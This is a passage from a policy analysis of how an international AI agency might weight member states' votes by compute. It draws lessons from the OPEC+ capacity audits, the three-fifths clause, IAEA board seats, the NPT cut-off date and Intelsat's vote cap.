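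The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented the incentive to build as a benefit. He said in a speech the day after the decision that the mechanism would "reward those who invest and those who believe there is growth", according to Reuters' *New OPEC+ Production Mechanism Will Help Stabilise Markets, Saudi Energy Minister Says* (2025). He also said the auditors would consider planned drilling and new projects, so a member could get credit for capacity it didn't yet have.

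A simple model illustrates how large the reward for adding capacity could be. Suppose OPEC+ divides a fixed total output among its members in proportion to their capacity. If total output is 90% of total capacity, and a member has a tenth of that capacity, one more barrel a day of capacity raises its target by 0.9 × (1 − 0.1), or 0.81 barrels. Adding 100,000 barrels a day of capacity would let the member sell 81,000 more barrels a day. At an assumed price of $60 a barrel, that is about $1.8 billion a year in revenue. Under a fixed baseline, the same investment would bring in no extra revenue until the member negotiated a higher baseline.

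That is a much stronger incentive than the IMF's, and probably stronger than a voting rule could create, since a government can sell oil as soon as it pumps it. OPEC+ also restricts how much oil its members produce while rewarding them for being able to produce more. In the same way, an agency that limits training runs and weights votes by compute would restrict what states do with chips while rewarding them for having chips.

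Compute would be easier to audit than oil capacity in one respect, because an inspector can count chips that are already in place. An engineer can only estimate an oil field's maximum output, and most OPEC+ members hadn't pumped freely for more than five years. A treaty could lose this advantage if it copied the definition of oil capacity too closely. If it counted data centres that could be running within 90 days, or that a state planned to build, governments would gain votes by keeping empty buildings ready and announcing large projects.

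### What the 2026 audits decided

The auditors had finished by mid-November 2026. OPEC's secretary-general, Haitham al-Ghais, said the production capacities had for the first time come from an "independent and objective process", according to AFP's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). Ministers met two weeks later but failed to turn these capacities into baselines.

*OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that Iraq held up the decision. The preliminary findings put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, which it considers too low. Kazakhstan has made the same complaint about its own figure. According to the official statement quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), the ministers endorsed the results "as a reference"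 for the 2027 baselines but noted that some countries wanted further talks with the consultants. Those talks are due to end by March 2027. The group will next consider baselines on 6 June 2027, nearly halfway through the year they were meant to cover, or earlier if the market allows.

Until then, the old arrangements continue in some form. Delegates said existing targets would apply for the first quarter of 2027, but the official statement listed none. *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather* (Johnston, 2026), an oil analyst's newsletter, notes that the group neither issued new targets nor explicitly extended the old ones. It also describes the estimate Iraq wants as unreasonably high.

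Iraq is asking for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, a fifth more than the auditors think it can produce. If the group cut everyone by 10%, a baseline of 4.9 million would give Iraq a target of 4.4 million and force it to idle some wells. With a baseline of 5.9 million, its target would be 5.3 million, which is more than the auditors think it can pump, so it would not have to reduce output. A member can therefore gain from an exaggerated figure without drilling new wells. Under compute-weighted voting, states would have a similar reason to overstate their chips, and inspectors would have to check for declared chips that are broken or don't exist, as well as for hidden ones.

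The wars in the Gulf and Ukraine made these disputes worse by damaging the oil industry in several member countries. The analyst Jorge Leon told AFP that each of those countries can plausibly describe its shortfall as temporary. The first round was an unusually hard test, and a second may go better in calmer conditions.

Iraq may not stay in OPEC for the audit. In June 2026 its officials had considered leaving but planned to remain and seek a higher quota, according to Reuters' *Iraq to consider all options if OPEC quota is not raised* (2026). By the end of November they were considering suspending Iraq's membership or leaving, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026). A senior Iraqi official said that Saudi Arabia had rejected the request for a higher quota and that Iraq would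 no longer hold back its plans to expand production. The United States has also pressed Iraq to leave, so the audit isn't the only reason it might go.

Although the UAE was the obvious beneficiary of a rule that rewards capacity, it announced on 28 April 2026, while the audits were still under way, that it would leave OPEC on 1 May. AFP attributes the exit to a dispute over production quotas. The UAE itself said it wanted to prioritise expanding capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The Russian publication Внешнеэкономические связи, in *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (2026), instead reports a grievance that Arab allies had failed to protect the country from Iranian attacks.

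The UAE seems to have wanted to sell more oil all along, and a higher baseline was one way to get permission. If it had expanded capacity mainly to win a larger baseline, it would have had less reason to continue after leaving the group, but the International Energy Agency expects its output to exceed 5 million barrels a day in 2027. Most states likewise build data centres for reasons unrelated to voting weight.

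The UAE has left OPEC, and the capacity it built as a member now competes with the group. The US Energy Information Administration calculates that losing the UAE cuts OPEC's share of world crude output from 35% to 31%, according to *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (Times of Oman, 2026). An AI agency that limits training runs would face the same danger if a member built chips to gain votes and then left.

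### Automatic and negotiated formulas

The IMF and OPEC+ differ mainly in how reliably a larger measured total leads to larger rights. The table compares the IMF's practice, the OPEC+ mechanism as ministers approved it in 2025, and a compute-weighted rule that recalculates votes every year. The comparison assumes that OPEC+ targets are strictly proportional to capacity.

| | IMF reserves | OPEC+ capacity | Compute-weighted voting |
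|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more points of the measured total earn | About 0.15 points of quota | Ten points of the group's output | Ten points of the vote |
| Recalculation | When members agree | Every year | Every year |
| Value of the reward | Votes and access to loans | Oil to sell at once | Votes |

In Costello and Grainger's model of grandfathering, the incentive is the size of the reward multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An automatic, audited formula raises that chance to nearly one. A state that has to negotiate for its reward will expect other members to resist, and may reasonably decide to buy only the chips it would want without the extra votes. An automatic rule therefore gives states a stronger reason to build than a negotiated one, even if both use the same formula.

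The two cases are consistent with this reasoning but don't prove it. No country is known to have built up reserves to raise its quota under the IMF's negotiated system, but the reward for doing so was tiny and uncertain. Members stand to gain a lot under the OPEC+ mechanism, but it has existed for only a year, much less time than a major oil project takes, and no member is known to have drilled because of it. States could react more quickly to a compute rule, because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about four months, well within an annual counting cycle.

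The OPEC+ process also turned out to be less automatic than it first appeared. The trade journal MEES (2025) wrote that the audits would "inform" the baselines, and the official statement, quoted in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes*, called them a "reference". Ministers still had to turn the figures into baselines, and Iraq could use that step to reopen the argument. If drafters want an automatic rule, the treaty has to say that the count takes effect on a given date unless the members vote to stop it, and it has to name the auditor and the method for every state in advance. If members choose these after the first results are in, each state will judge the method by its own result.

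Such clauses can't stop a dissatisfied state from leaving, which makes large members hard to overrule. OPEC+ can survive without a small producer more easily than without Iraq, OPEC's second-largest. If A disputes its count in the four-state agency, the others must weigh keeping the figure accurate against the risk of losing 60% of the compute they oversee. They will probably give way to A more often than to D. An automatic formula may therefore bind small holders more strictly than large ones.

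Negotiated shares have a different weakness because they go out of date. The IMF has kept its members despite a large gap between China's quota and its calculated share, but economies grow by a few percent a year, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Suppose the four-state agency fixes votes at the start and reviews them after five years, and that A, B and C triple their compute every year while D quadruples its own. By the review, D holds about 18% of the compute but still has 5% of the votes. If the review fails, as the IMF's attempts at realignment have, D will be in much the same position as the UAE, which left OPEC after years of asking for a larger quota.

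A drafter should weigh each weakness according to the agency's mandate. An agency that only sets testing standards loses little if states build a few more chips, so it can keep vote shares accurate by recalculating them automatically. The incentive to build is a greater risk for an agency that limits the stock of compute. Out-of-date votes are also less of a problem there, because while the limit holds, no state can outgrow the others as quickly as D does in this example. Such an agency would do better to change vote shares only by agreement, even though some members will then be under-represented for years.

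## Check two cases where the disputed activity itself earned votes or seats

An IMF quota brings loans as well as votes, and an OPEC+ baseline brings no votes. In two other cases, states gained seats on a governing body through the disputed activity itself. The US Constitution of 1787 gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress for the people they enslaved, although some of its drafters wanted Congress to be able to stop the import of more enslaved people. The IAEA, the model for Belfield's AI agency, reserves seats on its board for states with advanced nuclear industries.

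The comparison with 1787 applies only to the incentive the formula created. The formula counted enslaved people, and nothing else about their situation resembles owning chips.

### The three-fifths rule and its critics

The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 agreed that population would determine each state's seats in the House of Representatives. Delegates from South Carolina and Georgia wanted enslaved people to count in full, although they couldn't vote. Several northern delegates wanted to leave them out. The compromise gave each state a count of

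N = F + 3/5 × S

where F is its free population (without untaxed Native Americans) and S its enslaved population. One more enslaved person raised the count by three-fifths, whether that person was born in the state or arrived on a slave ship.

On 11 July, Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania objected that he could never give the slave trade the encouragement such a count would provide, according to James Madison's notes, excerpted in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Constitutional Convention*. By August a committee had produced a draft that also barred Congress from prohibiting slave imports or taxing exports. The scholar Dennis Rasmussen, quoted in Liberty Fund (2022), calls this draft "conspicuously proslavery".

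On 8 August Morris moved to count only "free" inhabitants. He argued that the draft not only let southern states import people but encouraged them to do so by promising more votes. He added that northern states would have to send their militias to defend the South against the people it enslaved. His motion lost by ten states to one, with only New Jersey in favour. The notes appear in *Debates in the Philadelphia Convention Over the Foreign Slave Trade* (2025), a collection from the University of Wisconsin's Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC).

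On 21 August, Luther Martin of Maryland proposed letting Congress ban or tax slave imports instead of changing the count. Since five enslaved people counted as three free ones, he said, a constitution that protected imports would encourage them. He also argued that slavery weakened states which the others had to defend, and that protecting the trade was inconsistent with the principles of the revolution. A drafter dealing with compute can likewise change what earns votes or give the agency power to limit whatever earns them.

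John Rutledge of South Carolina replied that he didn't see how the section could encourage imports, but the notes record no reason. He said the real question was whether the southern states would join the Union at all. This participation constraint dominated the rest of the debate. Charles Pinckney said South Carolina would never accept a plan that prohibited the trade. James Wilson of Pennsylvania doubted the threat, since some of the same delegates had predicted that their states would soon stop importing people anyway.

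Roger Sherman of Connecticut had offered a more substantial defence on 8 August. He argued that the rule represented the free people of the South according to the taxes they paid, and counted enslaved people only to estimate those taxes. The Constitution did use the same count to divide "direct" taxes among the states, so an extra enslaved person could bring a state a larger tax bill as well as more votes. Using one count for both purposes also discourages states from distorting it. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts recalled that southern delegates had rated enslaved people below free ones when Congress was dividing up taxes, but now called them equal. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina answered that the northern states had switched sides too.

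Morris expected the tax to do little because the federal government would raise its money from trade duties and excises. He was right. Congress levied direct taxes in only a few years before the Civil War. The Heritage Foundation's *Three-fifths Clause* describes the tax provision as a concession that slave states hated making in exchange for the counting rule, but they seldom had to pay the tax. A yearly charge on each unit of compute could offset the votes the unit earns, but only if the agency collects it.

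The delegates agreed that Congress could not ban slave imports before 1808 and could tax them at no more than $10 a person. A committee had proposed 1800. Charles Cotesworth Pinckney of South Carolina proposed 1808 instead, and seven states, including three from New England, voted for the change. So for twenty years a state could gain votes by importing slaves, and the national government had no power to stop it.

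Madison's notes are an imperfect record. *25 August* (Hazzard, 2019) reports the historian Mary Sarah Bilder's argument that Madison probably did not write up the last three and a half weeks of the convention until 1789. Morris's speech predates those weeks, and Martin's comes shortly before them or at their start. The doubt matters most for Madison's own protest on 25 August that twenty years of imports would do all the harm anyone could fear.

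### How many seats the rule was worth

The Constitution gave each state a negotiated number of seats in its first delegation. Rufus King of Massachusetts complained that the southern states had received more seats than even a three-fifths count would justify. The first apportionment based on a census took effect in March 1793, with one seat for every 33,000 people counted (CSAC, *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation*, 2021). The table applies that ratio to the 1790 census under three counting rules, dropping fractions of a seat.

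| State | Seats if only free people counted | Seats under the three-fifths rule | Seats if everyone counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 13 | 19 | 22 |
| Maryland | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| North Carolina | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| South Carolina | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Georgia | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Kentucky | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| New York | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Other eight states | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 90 | 105 | 111 |

The six southern states in the table held 47 of the 105 seats, or 45%. They would have held 37% if only free people had counted, and 48% if everyone had. The count of free people is the better baseline for what slaveholders gained, because enslaved people had no say in how anyone used those seats. Some writers compare with the count of everyone instead, and so describe the rule as a limit on southern power. Marquette Law School's *What Difference Did the Constitution's Three-Fifths Clause Really Make?*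 (2013) notes that in 1850 the South had about 39% of the population, free and enslaved, and 38% of the House. The incentive is the same under either baseline, because each additional enslaved person added three-fifths of a person to the count.

### Whether votes or profit drove imports

At 33,000 counted people per seat, a state needed 55,000 more enslaved people to gain one seat, about half the number South Carolina held in 1790. The buyer paid the full price of each person, while the whole state shared the extra fraction of a seat, so a planter who cared only about votes would have done better to leave the buying to others.

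The southern delegates defended importing enslaved people almost entirely on economic grounds. General Pinckney said that more enslaved people would mean more produce, more cargo for northern ships and more revenue for the treasury. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that Virginia and Maryland could raise enslaved people more cheaply than they could import them, whereas the "sickly rice swamps" further south needed imports. In July, General Pinckney and Pierce Butler had openly sought more votes by demanding that enslaved people be counted in full, so they seem unlikely to have hidden that motive here to avoid alarming the North.

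The states' actions are better evidence. Virginia gained six seats from the rule, more than any other state, but it had already banned slave imports and it voted against extending the trade to 1808. General Pinckney thought Virginia would profit from a national ban, because the people its planters already held would rise in value. South Carolina suspended imports in 1787 and kept them closed until 1803, even though importing slaves would have earned it more representation under the Constitution throughout that time. It reopened the trade when cotton was spreading and the Louisiana Purchase had opened new land to planters.

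Traders then brought roughly 40,000 people into Charleston in the four years before the federal ban. If all of them had stayed in South Carolina and lived to be counted in 1810, they would have earned the state about two-thirds of a seat.

Historians generally explain the imports by planters' demand for labour, and have paid more attention to the political power the clause gave slaveholders. Morris and Martin were right that the formula rewarded imports, but the reward was probably minor next to the profits. In most cases, the votes earned by building compute would also be minor next to the profits from it.

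The greater damage came from the seats that states gained for people already enslaved there. The Heritage Foundation notes that few people in 1787 foresaw how much power the three-fifths clause would give the slave states in the House and in presidential elections. In 1820 the House voted 90 to 87 for the compromise that admitted Missouri as a slave state, and the slave states owed far more than three seats to the clause. The rule lasted until the Civil War ended slavery. The Fourteenth Amendment then counted everyone in full and added a penalty for states that denied men the vote. This history suggests that the power compute-weighted votes would give to those who already have chips is a greater concern than the chips states might build to gain votes.

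### How the IAEA fills its reserved seats

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members with one vote each. Mayhew (2026), in *A Long and Tiresome Journey*, uses the agency's archives to trace the rules for choosing them. All member states elect 22 for two-year terms, and these members can't stand for immediate re-election. The outgoing board designates the other 13 each year.

Under Article VI of the agency's statute, the board first designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, "including the production of source materials" (mainly natural uranium). If any of the statute's eight areas of the world has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced state in that area. It can designate the same states every year, and in 1969 the United States described the states then designated as "11 de facto permanent members".

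The statute doesn't define "most advanced". In 1988 a working group tried dividing the board's seats by six measures: number of states, population, nuclear power, research capability, uranium production and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of indicators but couldn't agree on their weights. The outgoing board therefore uses its own judgement to make the choice.

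States gained most from this rule by helping to write it. Twelve countries negotiated the draft statute in 1956, and eleven of them received designated seats on the first board. The twelfth, Belgium, took turns with a few other uranium producers in another set of seats, which the agency later abolished.

### South Africa's seat

South Africa was one of the twelve, and the board designated it from 1957 as the most advanced state in its area. Its uranium industry was older than the agency, so it can't have created the industry to win a board seat. Nearly all the gold mines around Johannesburg contained uranium, and the country had already built plants to extract it with American and British help.

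In September 1976 the agency's General Conference asked the board to review the designation. The resolution, the IAEA's *Designation of Members to the Board of Governors* (1976), objects that the apartheid government had no claim to represent Africa and didn't cooperate with the rest of the continent on nuclear energy. It doesn't dispute South Africa's technical rank. In June 1977 the board designated Egypt instead. Egypt, which already had an elected seat (IAEA, *Election of Members to the Board of Governors*, 1976), had only a small research reactor and no uranium industry comparable to South Africa's.

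The board's choice is hard to reconcile with Article VI, which specifies the most advanced state in an area, not the most representative one. The choice shows that meeting a technical criterion doesn't guarantee a state a seat if the members applying the criterion object strongly to that state. That uncertainty weakens any incentive to build in order to win a seat. It would also worry a state in A's position, which might want its protection written into the treaty as a number.

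Removing a state from the board also put inspections at risk. When delegates debated South Africa's place at the General Conference in 1979, the IAEA's Director General reminded them that the agency had been inspecting the country's only operating reactor since 1965 and was due to inspect two power plants as well. Meanwhile, South Africa was secretly developing nuclear weapons with uranium from an enrichment plant that the agency didn't inspect (Wellerstein, *Nuclear Others*, 2012). It later gave up the weapons and returned to the board, which elected it chair in 2016 (SAnews, *SA elected as chair of IAEA Board of Governors*, 2016).

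### Whether anyone built a nuclear industry for a seat

Mayhew's history covers seventy years of disputes over the board and mentions no state that expanded its nuclear industry to win a seat. It is a history of negotiations, so it might miss such a motive in a national energy ministry. But the motive seems unlikely, because a nuclear power programme costs billions of dollars and a designated seat brings one vote in 35.

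States that wanted seats usually tried to change the criteria to suit the industry they already had. In 1956 Belgium, whose colony in the Congo mined uranium, argued that uranium producers were entitled to representation. By 1969 the Congo was independent, and Belgium proposed basing seats on nuclear generating capacity and fuel-cycle work. In 1982 Spain proposed designating the states with the most generating capacity, as verified by the agency, and projected that 20 would qualify the following year. Spain later explained that, after making progress in nuclear energy, states wanted more responsibility.

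Latin America is the best place to look for a race, where Argentina and Brazil were close rivals for a single designated seat. Brazil held it in 1957, Argentina in 1963 and Brazil again in 1973. In each of those years the other country had an elected seat, so losing the designation didn't mean leaving the board. When China joined in 1984, members agreed without discussion to add a designated seat for it, which spared them a contest over which country to displace.

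Later growth in nuclear industries has earned few new seats. In 1999 members approved an amendment that would raise the number of designated seats from 13 to 18, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of members formally accept it. By 2025 only 68 of the 120 needed had accepted it, and the target rises as more states join the agency. A drafter who expects the leading states to change should include a way to update the list in the original treaty.

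### Civil capability and weapons

Article VI rewards activity that the IAEA exists to promote. The agency's statute authorises it to encourage both research on peaceful nuclear energy and its practical use throughout the world. A state that builds reactors to improve its rank helps the agency do that.

Having nuclear weapons does not in itself earn a state a seat. Pakistan's 1969 proposal to give permanent seats to the nuclear-weapon states (defined by the Non-Proliferation Treaty as those that tested a weapon before 1967) found little support. But seats are not fully separate from weapons, because an enrichment plant makes a state more advanced in civil technology and can also produce material for bombs.

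Compute resembles enrichment when an agency limits training runs. The IAEA is therefore a good precedent for an AI agency like Belfield's, but a poor one for an agency that limits the stock of compute.

### Rewards for quantity and rewards for rank

The three-fifths rule counted every additional person, while the IAEA's rule depends only on which states are ahead. Most new nuclear capacity therefore earns no seats, because the leading states already have theirs and those far behind can't catch up by building one or two reactors.

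Suppose the four-state agency reserves two council seats for the largest holders of compute, and A and B take them with 60 and 20 units. Under compute-weighted voting, adding 6 units while the other states add none would raise a state's vote share by 2.3 percentage points for A, 4.5 for B, 4.8 for C and 5.4 for D. With reserved seats, the same 6 units would gain A, B and D nothing, but C would pass B, with 21 units to 20, and take its seat.

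Ranking thus removes most states' incentive to build and concentrates it among close rivals. If a unit costs $10 billion and a seat is worth $6 billion to C, the seat covers 10% of the cost of the six units it needs. If C already held 19 units, it would need only two more, and the seat would cover 30%. B could then retake its seat by adding two units of its own. Under a ranking, each state's target rises whenever its rival builds, whereas the clinker plants had a fixed target of half their historical output.

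Because "most advanced" is vague, no state can be sure that one more reactor will raise its rank, which helps the IAEA avoid such races. Compute is easier to count, so B and C would know exactly how many more chips one had than the other. A drafter who reserves seats by rank should give the runner-up another route onto the council, as Argentina and Brazil had, and could require a challenger to lead by a wide margin before it takes a seat.

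Ranking also gives the largest holder less reason to join than compute-weighted voting does. A would have one vote on the council, the same as B, with three times as much compute. The advanced nuclear states could accept one vote each partly because they expected to block important decisions together. In 1985 Belgium said that no reform of the board had any chance unless it preserved their "blocking third". The IAEA also has little power over the nuclear programmes of its most powerful members, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't oblige the nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections. An AI agency that could idle half of A's chips would have to offer A more than a reserved seat.

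## Reduce what new compute earns: counting dates, caps and compression

If a drafter concludes that A won't join unless its votes reflect its compute, the treaty can still reduce the votes a state gains from each new unit of compute. It can count only the compute that states held on a past date, cap any one state's vote share, or make votes rise more slowly than compute.

### Counting from a past date

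Suppose negotiators circulate a draft in 2027 that bases votes on compute at the end of 2025, when A, B, C and D held 60, 20, 15 and 5 units. Each state keeps its share whatever it builds afterwards. If D adds 5 units, its vote share stays at 5% instead of rising to 9.5%. The others lose no vote share, so they have no reason to match it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) uses a date in this way, recognising a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met the condition, and no other member may have nuclear weapons. The date also affects voting power, because an amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every member on the IAEA's board at the time. Building a bomb now would therefore not give a country a veto over amendments,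 although winning a board seat would.

The United States and the Soviet Union proposed the date on 24 August 1967, almost eight months after it had passed. The U.S. Department of State's *Aide-Memoire on the Draft Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1967) says the definition is meant to prevent an increase in the number of nuclear-weapon states. It justifies the date by citing a UN resolution of late 1966. That resolution had urged all states to do nothing that would help nuclear weapons spread while the talks continued, so a country that went ahead with nuclear weapons afterward could hardly claim it had no warning.

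Earlier drafts lacked a fixed date. The Soviet draft of 1965 distinguished states "possessing" nuclear weapons from the rest, and the British delegate objected that a country could put off joining until it had built its own (Shaker 2016). A compute treaty would have the same fault if it counted each late joiner's compute on the day it joined. Suppose A, B and C have fixed votes for their 95 units, and D stays outside while it grows from 5 units to 20. D would then enter with 20 of 115 votes, or 17.4%, instead of 5%. The treaty should count late joiners' compute on the same past date as everyone else's.

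The American draft of August 1965 included a cut-off but left the date blank, so governments knew for more than sixteen months that a cut-off was coming. No sixth country tested a weapon in that time, but a bomb programme takes years, while a data centre can take as little as four months. A blank date in a compute treaty would therefore give governments plenty of time to race to build data centres before the cut-off.

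### What the 1967 cut-off did not prevent

India, Brazil and, more mildly, Sweden complained that the NPT stopped newcomers from making nuclear weapons while letting the five existing nuclear powers continue. India's delegate argued that existing arsenals caused the weapons to spread, so a treaty that dealt only with newcomers was treating a symptom. A counting date for compute invites a similar complaint. It removes D's reason to build compute for votes, but as long as the date stands, A keeps 60% of the votes and can go on building.

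Government papers suggest that India mainly wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. According to IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival paper from an Indian defence institute, the government had decided to reject the treaty before the final joint draft appeared in March 1968. China counted as a nuclear-weapon state because it had tested a bomb in 1964. India had missed the cut-off and could join only by giving up the option of building one. M.A. Husain, an Indian official, privately doubted the argument about the five powers' growing arsenals, but advised keeping it to justify rejecting the treaty. Weiss (2009), in *India and the NPT*, likewise describes a country that built weapons while it condemned the rules as discriminatory. A fairer formula might therefore not have brought India in. A past cut-off date is least acceptable to a state that expects to grow, because joining fixes its disadvantage.

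India exploded a nuclear device on 18 May 1974. The test did not make it a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, because a country that tests after the treaty's cut-off date can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state and would have to stop making weapons. Formal recognition would require amending the date, as Outlook India's *Inbuilt Bias* points out, and any of the five recognised nuclear-weapon states could block the amendment. The parties had never amended the treaty when New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* appeared. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear goods, agreed to allow nuclear trade with India, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*. India thus gained one of the practical benefits of NPT membership without joining.

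The reward for building compute after a cut-off date depends on the chance that members will later move the date forward to include it. If D thinks that chance is one in five, each new unit still earns it an expected 0.19 points, compared with 0.95 if there were no date. A drafter can lower that chance by making the date as hard to amend as the NPT's.

### Which date to choose

A counting date works only if it comes before states start to act on it. The European Commission published its first ideas for emissions trading in March 2000 and its formal proposal on 23 October 2001, according to EU Monitor's *Scheme for greenhouse gas emission allowance trading within the EC* (2001). Because the first permits depended on emissions from 2001 to 2004, companies could still change the figures for three full years after the proposal.

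The Commission was stricter about the second period, which began in 2008. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) explains that the Commission told governments to rely on data from before 2005, so that companies could not earn more permits by changing what they did once the scheme was running. Governments have also used cut-offs for each other. The funding guidelines for phasing down HFCs, refrigerant gases that warm the climate, include a cut-off that limits which factory capacity is eligible (UNEP Ozone Secretariat). This discourages a country from building a plant to collect money for converting it.

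Costello and Grainger doubt that such look-back periods still work. Markets in pollution and fishing rights are now so widespread that almost everyone who uses an unregulated resource can anticipate one, so it is hard to find a period when behavior was unaffected. The problem is milder for compute. Treaty drafts have set limits in terms of compute since 2023, but compute-weighted votes are still too remote a prospect to change what governments build. The counting date therefore has to precede the first official proposal, but not all discussion of the idea, and the proposal should name the date.

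Their other doubt is that there may be no measurements of past use. This problem is more serious for compute, because inspectors can't visit a data centre as it was in 2025. They would have to reconstruct the earlier count from sales and electricity records, which can miss smuggled chips. China is only about a percentage point short of a veto under an 85% rule, so a disputed estimate could decide whether it had one for as long as that counting date applied.

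Shaker notes a related loophole in the NPT. A country that had secretly exploded a device before 1967 could have revealed it later and claimed the status of a nuclear-weapon state. Such concealment was far-fetched for explosions but is quite plausible for chips. If D could later prove that it had 5 hidden units on the counting date, its share would rise from 5% to 9.5%. The AI treaty should set a deadline for declarations and give no votes for compute that a state declares afterwards.

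### When frozen votes go stale

Frozen votes soon stop matching states' compute, and a state whose compute grows faster than the rest ends up with too few. IMF quotas also go out of date, though more slowly. The IMF's *Reform of Quota and Voice in the International Monetary Fund* (2008) acknowledged that many members' quotas would remain well out of line even after the increases it proposed for 54 countries, and called for regular adjustments. Members agreed to one more realignment in 2010 but have not agreed to another since.

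A treaty could schedule a recount, but states would know the date and could time their building to it. Suppose votes stay frozen for five years and members then recalculate them from current compute. A unit that D installs just before the recount earns votes for the next five years, undiluted by whatever the others build in that time. Under yearly recalculation, the same unit would earn only about one and a half years' worth of votes, so the scheduled recount more than triples the reward for a well-timed unit.

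Uncertainty about the counting date would make it harder for states to inflate their count. Nash argues in *Allocation and Uncertainty* that people find it harder to adjust their behaviour to an allocation rule when they are unsure of the law. A treaty could draw the recount date by lot from the months since the last one. If there were 60 possible months, a state that rented chips for one of them would have only a one-in-sixty chance of getting them counted. But chips bought early and kept would count whichever month was drawn. Averaging each state's compute over the whole period would have much the same effect without relying on chance.

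Åhman and colleagues propose a delay instead. Under their ten-year rule, each plant would receive permits according to its output a decade earlier. A new plant would get permits based on forecasts for its first ten years, and a closed plant would keep receiving permits for ten years.

With a ten-year delay, D's new units would still earn the usual votes, only later. If D values a reward 10% less for each year it has to wait, those votes are worth 35% of what they would be worth now, and an implied subsidy of 2.4% falls to 0.8%. But the rule suits cement kilns better than AI chips, which last only a few years, so all the chips the agency counted would already be scrap. A three-year delay would follow the real distribution of compute more closely, but it would leave 73% of the incentive in place.

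### Capping the largest share

A cap lets the agency keep votes up to date for everyone except the largest holder. At Intelsat, nobody on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, according to the Japanese space agency's copy of the voting article (JAXA, *Article IX*). Under the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971), each member's investment share matched its percentage of all use of the satellites. A member's votes depended on the part of that share that came mainly from international traffic.

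Suppose the four-state agency also caps A at 40% of the votes and divides the other 60% among B, C and D in proportion to their compute. B then has 30% of the votes, C 22.5% and D 7.5%.

With its vote capped at 40%, A gains no votes by building more. It also has less reason to respond when others build, because its share stays at 40% until B, C and D together hold more than 90 units, compared with 40 today. If they don't build, A could scrap 33 of its 60 units without losing any votes. An agency that wants the leading state to slow down should value these effects as much as removing the reward for building.

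The small holders' incentives change too. If D holds *d* units, its vote share under the cap is

60% × *d* / (35 + *d*)

since B and C hold 35 units between them. At 5 units, the marginal vote gain is 60 × 35 / 40², or about 1.31 points, up from 0.95 without the cap. C's rises from 0.85 to 0.94, and B's falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The small holders now compete for 60% of the votes with only 40 units among them, so each unit counts for more. If D adds 5 units, it gains 5.8 points instead of 4.5, and B and C bear the whole loss.

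The effect is stronger with real figures. The United States hosts three quarters of the world's compute. If a cap held it to 40% of the votes, the other states would divide the remaining 60% in proportion to their compute, and a very small holder would gain 2.4 times as many votes per unit of compute as it would without the cap. If control of the agency is worth 2.5% of the cost of the world's compute, the cap would raise that holder's implied subsidy from 2.5% to 6%. That increase could well decide where a company puts a data centre when two countries are closely matched, as the United Arab Emirates and the United States are.

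Intelsat avoided this by dividing the votes above the cap equally among the other board members. In the four-state example, A's surplus of 20 points gives B, C and D 6.7 points each, for totals of 26.7%, 21.7% and 11.7%. D has more votes than under proportional sharing but gains only 0.75 points from building another unit of compute. When D builds, A's share of the world's compute falls, so there is less surplus to divide, and D loses a third of the reduction.

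China's share of the votes depends heavily on the sharing rule. Under a 40% cap with proportional sharing, its 14% of the compute would give it 33.6% of the votes, just enough to block a decision that needs two-thirds. If sharing were equal and there were twenty other members, it would have about 16%.

A cap also takes away A's sole control, and that control may be why A wanted compute-weighted votes. Under a simple majority, B, C and D could outvote it by 60% to 40%. A two-thirds threshold would let A block the other three but not pass anything alone. Intelsat used the same threshold for substantive decisions and also required the support of at least four board members. But it also let all but three board members pass a decision regardless of their combined votes, so its largest member couldn't block a nearly united board. A state whose chips the agency could switch off might insist on leaving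 out that second route.

### Getting round a cap through allies

A state can escape a cap by placing compute in friendly countries. Suppose votes follow location, the cap uses proportional sharing, and A's companies move 10 units to E, a close ally that has just joined with no compute of its own. A still has 50 units out of 100, so it stays at the 40% cap. E has 10 of the 50 units outside A, so it gets a fifth of the remaining 60% of votes, or 12%. Together they have 52%, enough for a simple majority. Moving 20 units would give them the 60% that A had before the cap.

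Under equal sharing, E could join with no compute and still collect a quarter of A's surplus, or 5 points. Intelsat limited this by allowing small members onto its board mainly in groups, each with one representative and counted once. A compute treaty could also require small holders to share a representative before they received any of the surplus.

Counting by owner would stop A from gaining when its companies build in E, though A could still encourage E to buy its own chips. The treaty could also combine the votes of formal allies before applying the cap, but governments would argue over who counts as an ally, and members of an alliance don't always vote alike. A more practical protection is a double majority, which requires a majority of member states as well as a majority of weighted votes. Petróczy cites a proposal by Rapkin and Strand to introduce one at the IMF. In the five-state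 agency, A and E would then need a third state. The protection weakens if A can bring in several dependent states, so the agency should also control who joins.

### Taking square roots

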